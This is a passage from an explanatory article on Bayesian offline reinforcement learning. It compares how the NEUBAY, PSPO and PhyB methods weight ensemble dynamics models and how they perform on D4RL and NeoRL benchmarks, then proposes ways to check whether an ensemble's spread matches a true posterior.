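NEUBAY's performance relative to other methods depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets from reasonably good policies that covered a moderate range of situations. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, although the bandit example suggests a clearer advantage there. Cautious methods did better on data from reasonably good policies that covered only a narrow range of situations, and NEUBAY was among the best on only 3 of those 15 datasets.

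On one narrow dataset, from a one-legged hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54, while the best cautious method scored 111. Adding a moderate penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 106, so its lack of caution seems to have been the problem there. In the mazes, the same change made its results worse. Ni and colleagues attribute the maze failures to rewards that arrive only at the goal and to the difficulty of predicting the motion of a robot that keeps touching the walls and floor.

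They also replaced the policy with one that had no memory. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had scored clearly above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Adapting during an episode therefore mattered a great deal in the mazes but explains little of NEUBAY's success at walking and running.

All these scores are probably higher than someone with only a fixed dataset could expect, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, but a hospital could do it only by using the policies to treat patients. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by performance in the learned models instead, which would make the result depend even more on how well the ensemble represents the posterior.

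### PSPO: weights that depend on the value estimate

NEUBAY gives every member the same weight. PSPO, the algorithm in Lin and colleagues' work on posterior sampling, changes the weights throughout training. It uses ten members at a time and compares each with the critic, the network that currently estimates the values Q and V. For a batch of states and actions, member T receives the score

F(T) = average of [Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E_T V(s′)]²

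where E_T is the average over the next states that T predicts. The member's weight is proportional to exp(−βF(T)), with β = 1 in the main experiments. If two members score 1 and 3, the odds in favour of the first are e², or about 7 to 1.

The recorded next states do not appear in this formula and influence the weights only through the training of the members and the critic. A member with the wrong dynamics can therefore receive a high weight if its errors happen to match the critic's. The weights also depend on the unit of reward. Doubling all rewards and values would quadruple the scores and raise the odds from 7:1 to about 3,000:1, whereas a Dirichlet posterior over transitions would not change. Lin and colleagues call the result a "generalized posterior" and distinguish it from one based on the likelihood of observed transitions.

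They also show that the weights can reinforce themselves. Suppose two members start with equal weights. One predicts that a state leads to an outcome worth 1, and the other predicts an outcome worth −1. If the critic's first estimate for the state is slightly above zero, the optimistic member fits it better and gains weight, which raises the next estimate. With γ = 0.99, the process settles with 98% of the weight on the optimistic member. If the first estimate is slightly below zero, the pessimistic member ends up with 98% instead. No record in the data supports one prediction over the other, so Bayes's rule would leave the weights equal. Lin and colleagues derive a condition that rules out this behaviour, but they have not shown that their neural network experiments meet it.

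In those experiments, the weights changed during training, although the data stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues measured the effective number of models, which is ten if all ten models have equal weight and one if a single model has all the weight. On one dataset for the hopping robot, it fell from 5.2 early in training to 3.7 late. On the corresponding dataset for a two-legged walking robot, it rose from 1.4 to 3.4. For HalfCheetah, it never exceeded 2.0, so the policy learned mostly from one or two models.

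PSPO's main objective also draws a new member at every step, which gives the same expected return as the weighted mean model. The policy therefore trains on a single blended MDP, in which epistemic uncertainty, expressed as disagreement between members, makes the next state more random. Because no single member governs a whole episode, the policy gains nothing from finding out which member is correct.

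PSPO still performs well. It had the best score on 13 of 18 D4RL datasets and averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the closest of seven competitors. It was not the best on any of the three datasets collected by random policies. NEUBAY was not among the competitors, but the two papers have 12 datasets in common, on which PSPO averages 84.0 and NEUBAY 80.1. Without the dataset on which NEUBAY scored 54, NEUBAY is slightly ahead.

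When Lin and colleagues gave all members equal weights, the score fell by 2% to 68%, depending on the dataset. When they instead removed a term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data, it fell by 5% to 79%. So the weights help, but this doesn't show that they are justified beliefs. Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free", but the second result shows that it benefits from staying close to past behaviour, which is itself a form of caution.

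PSPO's models consistently predicted higher returns than the true ones. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism, but someone using the predictions to decide whether to deploy a policy would overestimate its value.

### A deliberately pessimistic posterior

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, describe a related method, PhyB, that weights the ensemble members cautiously. For each state and action, PhyB ranks the members by the estimated value of the next states they predict, keeps only the k members with the lowest values, and gives the most weight to the lowest. Like PSPO, it draws a new model at every step.

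If k stays the same, adding members to PhyB's ensemble lowers the estimated value on average or leaves it unchanged, because the lowest k of a larger group tend to be lower. By contrast, drawing more models from a Dirichlet posterior makes an estimate of the average value more precise without moving it in a particular direction. PhyB's "posterior" therefore combines a belief about the dynamics with a preference for caution, much as the pessimistic prior in the sepsis application does.

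### When the spread measures training instead of ignorance

An ensemble's members can also agree when the data leave much uncertain. In Valdettaro and Faisal's gridworld test, the value networks predicted returns directly instead of next states. They agreed however small the dataset was, because they were all learning the same number for each state, the value of one policy in the maximum-likelihood model.

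An ensemble of dynamics models has an advantage, because its members can disagree about actions that are missing from the data. But it can fail in the same way where there are a few records. Suppose the machine's owner trains ten networks on the same three survivals and one break. The best-fitting survival probability is 0.75, so every fully trained network would predict 0.75, which gives the machine a value of 3.08. The spread would be zero, although the Beta(4, 2) posterior has a standard deviation of 0.18. Training each network on a different resample of the records would restore some spread, but as with any bootstrap, the resamples would not include outcomes that never occurred.

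### How to test an ensemble's spread

Valdettaro and Faisal's experiment suggests a simple check, which is to train ensembles on nested subsets of the data, each to convergence, and compare their spreads. The spread should be wide for small subsets and shrink as records are added. If it depends mainly on how long the networks have trained, it does not measure ignorance of the dynamics.

A small finite problem allows a stricter comparison because its exact posterior is available. For the machine, the standard deviation of θ across the ensemble members should match that of the exact posterior with 4, 40 and 400 records. An ensemble that passes this test may still behave badly in a problem with 17 continuous measurements, but failing it would be a clear warning.

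To test ensembles on larger problems, researchers can generate many simulated environments from a known distribution, collect a dataset from each and train an ensemble on it. They then calculate one policy's value in every member and in the environment that produced the data. If the members were independent draws from the correct posterior, the true value would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the members' values. It would lie outside the range of the N members in 2/(N + 1) of cases, which is 18% for ten members and 2% for 100. A much higher rate would show that the ensemble is overconfident.

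A correlation between spread and error is weaker evidence. Ni and colleagues measured the rank correlation between their ensemble's spread and its error in predicting the next state, and it was below 0.6 in 5 of 18 tests. They reasonably argue that NEUBAY uses the spread only to decide when to stop a simulation, so the spread just has to exceed the threshold when errors are severe. Reading the spread as a posterior also requires its size to be right, and the rank correlation could be perfect even if every spread were ten times too small.

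An analyst with one real dataset cannot generate new environments, but can hide part of the data. For example, the analyst could remove every record of one treatment, train the ensemble on the rest, and check how often that treatment's outcomes fall within the ensemble's predicted range. This tests the implicit prior where it matters most, on actions without records. However, the test can only use treatments that doctors tried, and the ones they avoided may work differently.
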